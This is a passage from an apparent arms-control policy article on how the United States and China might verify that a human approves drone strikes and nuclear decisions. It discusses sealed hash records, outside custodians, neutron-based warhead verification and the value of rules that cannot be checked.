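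This would prove that on the day of the visit, an order to fire had to come from the console. To detect later changes, inspectors could keep a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the weapon-release code. They could also attach a sensor that picks up faint radiation from the drone's electronics and reports unfamiliar patterns. Pentagon-funded researchers used a similar method to detect malicious software more than 99 percent of the time, though Mittelsteadt warns that aging circuits and radar jammers could make the sensor less accurate.

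Constant monitoring could be dangerous in a crisis. CNAS points out that a harmless software update on the eve of a conflict might set off an alarm that the other side mistook for evidence of cheating. The 2025 paper *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* raises the possibility that secure hardware could let states prove their drones require a human in the loop, but each government would first have to trust the hardware.

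Neither government is likely to let the other inspect its nuclear command system. The European Leadership Network recommends that nuclear-armed states repeatedly review their own safeguards as they add AI. The Arms Control Association proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI actions leading to nuclear escalation. Washington and Beijing could tell each other that they had done a review or installed a firebreak, but neither could verify the other's claim.

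After an attack, investigators would at least have wreckage, radar tracks and radio intercepts. Altmann lists two signs that a machine acted alone: a reaction too fast for a person, and a swarm that splits into more groups than the available operators could control. Neither sign is conclusive if an officer approved the whole operation in advance, as Bessent's loosest wording allows. The best evidence would be in the attacker's files, which it could withhold or rewrite.

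### A sealed record, step by step

Gubrud and Altmann proposed a way to stop governments from rewriting these files. The table follows their method through an invented American drone strike.

| Time | Event | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 10:14:00 | The console shows the operator a missile launcher | The camera image, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls |
| 10:14:50 | The operator selects the launcher and orders the drone to fire | The commands, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander |
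| 10:14:51 | A device on the console calculates a hash of this record | The hash and the time |
| 10:14:53 | The drone fires | The time and a hash of the drone's own data, in a second device on board |
| 10:14:54 | The console sends its hash to the drone | A copy on the drone, as evidence that the two were in contact |
| That evening | The Americans send the hashes to an outside custodian | Hashes and times only |
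| Four months later | China claims that no human approved the strike | The Americans hand over the original record, and the custodian calculates its hash again |

If the new hash matches the old one, nobody has altered the record since the strike. The custodian also checks that the console's time is earlier than the drone's, because otherwise the operator's command could not have caused the shot. Gubrud and Altmann call the devices "glass boxes" because everyone would know how their hardware and software worked.

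Altmann suggests waiting months before opening a record, so that it no longer helps anyone in the fighting. He would open some records at random as well as those in dispute. The two armed forces would more readily accept a system limited to disputes, but then nobody would check strikes that drew no complaint.

The original proposal names an international treaty organization as the custodian, but no such organization exists. Altmann thinks a trusted intermediary could fill that role before there is a treaty. Washington and Beijing might also send the hashes directly to each other, since nobody can reconstruct a long video from its hash.

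Short entries are less safe because they are easier to guess. If an entry contained only a time and one of 10,000 operator codes, there would be 864 million possible entries a day, and an ordinary graphics card could try them all in about a second. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, solve this problem in a similar system by adding secret random data to each part of a record before hashing it, and then combine the hashes into one. With this method, the Americans could reveal the time and the operator's code, and prove that both came from the sealed record, without releasing the camera image.

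A rival could still count the hashes to see how fast an army was fighting. Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative* that as analytical tools improve, governments may learn more from monitoring data than its owners expected. Sending a single combined hash each day would hide the pace of attacks, but it would give the owner longer to tamper with the devices before anyone else held a copy of the hash.

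Sealing the records takes little computing. In tests by Perry and Zhukov, sealing one record took 157 milliseconds and produced 79 bytes, so a thousand strikes would produce about 79 kilobytes. Altmann notes that armed forces already routinely record their remote-controlled attacks. However, he wrote in 2024 that engineers still had to develop and test the glass boxes, and that someone needed to study systematically how a government might cheat.

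### What a sealed record leaves unproved

A sealed record, like a log of a training run, may be false from the start. For example, a program could send the order with an officer's code while the console stored video recorded the week before. Gubrud and Altmann admitted that it is hard to prove a particular person gave a command, and AI-generated video has since weakened the evidence from their camera. But a forger would need to prepare the fake before the strike and make it match the drone's data. The method is therefore much better at preventing a cover-up after a mistake than at exposing a government that planned to cheat.

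It also cannot prove that the operator thought about the decision. Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) describes a person who presses a fire button every time a light comes on, with no other information. That person would pass every check in the table. The record might still expose the worst cases, because it includes what the operator saw and when. If an officer approved 400 buildings in 20 minutes, it would show an average of three seconds for each. But an officer could also wait a full minute before each approval without thinking about the target.

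Gubrud and Altmann would apply a stricter standard, requiring a commander to be able to tell combatants from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment. A military that uses AI to find targets would probably reject it, since it would have to redo much of the work by hand.

Sealed records would be of little use after a nuclear launch, because there might be nobody left to open them. Sealing only the leader's order would also not address the danger of a false alarm, because the record would show a human decision even if faulty software had prompted it. The two governments could instead seal their warning data and their officers' assessments. After a false alarm that ended safely, a government willing to admit that its sensors had failed could show the other how its officers had caught the mistake.

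A drone without a glass box leaves no sealed record. Nuclear inspectors had a similar problem with secret sites. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), inspections designed around declared facilities repeatedly missed undeclared ones, although other countries discovered the weapons programs, or the governments running them gave up, before they produced a bomb. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann expect intelligence agencies to notice any secret program big enough to be a strategic threat. Their expectation doesn't cover a few undeclared drones, which could still start a clash at sea.

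A missing record does not prove cheating. Enemy fire might destroy the console. A drone that explodes on impact would have to send its data back before it hit the target, and jamming could prevent that.

### Confirming a warhead without revealing its design

Inspectors face a similar conflict between proof and secrecy when a country dismantles nuclear warheads. They need to know that an object is a real warhead and not a dummy, but its design is secret.

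In 2014, the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak published a solution, which Perry and Zhukov cite. Inspectors compare the object with a warhead they trust, such as one they picked at random from a deployed missile. A machine sends neutrons through each object toward a set of detectors. The pattern of neutrons would reveal the design, so the owner secretly loads the detectors with the opposite pattern beforehand. If 300 neutrons will reach one detector and 700 will reach another, the owner loads them with 700 and 300. Both finish at about 1,000, and the inspectors learn only that the readings match. If a dummy let 450 neutrons through to the first detector, that detector would finish at 1,150 instead of about 1,000.

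The owner could try to cheat by loading one set of detectors to suit the dummy. To prevent this, the inspectors choose at random which set goes with which object, so the trick has a 50 percent chance of failing each time. Over five rounds, they would have about a 97 percent chance of catching it.

Perry and Zhukov note that these methods often need special equipment and measure a warhead only once. Their own system gives each warhead a "passport" that records every move and repair. Each sealed entry contains the hash of the one before it, so an altered entry would no longer match the hash stored in the next. The owner also proves mathematically that each new entry follows the treaty's rules, without revealing its contents. The prototype took about 37 minutes to produce a proof, which the other side could check in 23 milliseconds. Producing a proof this way is fast enough for moving warheads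 between depots but too slow for approving strikes in a battle.

The passports also depend on honest entries. Perry and Zhukov argue that the United States and Russia have strong reasons to keep accurate inventories, because thieves or terrorists might get hold of a misplaced warhead. Armies have a weaker reason to keep honest records of their strikes, since they do so to learn from them. Perry and Zhukov say that researchers would need to know more about how China manages its warheads before adapting the system.

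The neutron test works because the warhead is still there to measure, and a dummy would pass only if it had the right materials in the right places. An approval is over in a second, inspectors have no model of a careful decision to compare it with, and faking one takes only the right code. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues more broadly that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that independent experts can check, and that methods for examining the inside of an AI model are not yet mature enough to replace them.

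### Whether an uncheckable rule is worth having

The argument against such a rule is that either side could break it and would rarely be caught. Altmann adds that fear of the other side cheating can lead even an honest government to secretly keep forbidden weapons.

CNAS found that complete bans have usually lasted longer than rules allowing a weapon in some circumstances but not others. In the early twentieth century, governments tried to limit submarine attacks and the bombing of cities, but the limits collapsed in wartime. The Shenzhen rule resembles those failed limits because it permits autonomous weapons but restricts their use.

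Some unverified bans hold. Gubrud and Altmann note that states regularly avoid expanding bullets and blinding lasers, although the bans on them have no compliance measures. According to CNAS, an agreement's legal status has little effect on whether it succeeds, and fear that an enemy will respond in kind matters much more. Doctors can recognize the wounds from these weapons, so the victim knows when to respond, but the victim of an autonomous strike may never find out that no human approved it. Uppsala University (2026) reports that nearly 40 percent of arms-control agreements have no oversight at all, and calls this choice "fragile".

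A better argument for the rule is that it changes how a country's own armed forces work. Once a government puts the rule into its orders, engineers have to design consoles that wait for confirmation, and instructors have to teach crews when to refuse. The government can also put the rule into its contracts with weapons suppliers. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, argues that African governments buying AI-enabled weapons can set enforceable conditions without waiting for a global treaty. The United States and China have far more influence over their own suppliers than those governments have over theirs.

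The rule would also affect who takes the blame for an accident. A draft UN text on autonomous weapons calls for oversight by a "responsible chain of command", according to Human Rights Watch (2026). If a rule requires human approval, a government that blames the software for a strike is admitting that it broke the rule. It has to name the officer who approved the strike or explain why nobody approved it.

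None of this can happen until the Shenzhen understanding leads to a written order that commanders can follow or disobey.

Governments also have to decide how much proof is enough. In 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to enforce a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgments about acceptable risk, not scientific findings. The treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

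Paul Nitze, a former American deputy defense secretary whom Mittelsteadt quotes, thought verification should detect a serious violation "in time to respond effectively". Sealed records could meet that standard after a single clash at sea, when diplomats might argue for months over who was responsible. In a war, the records would come much too late, because the side that cheated might win before anyone opened them.
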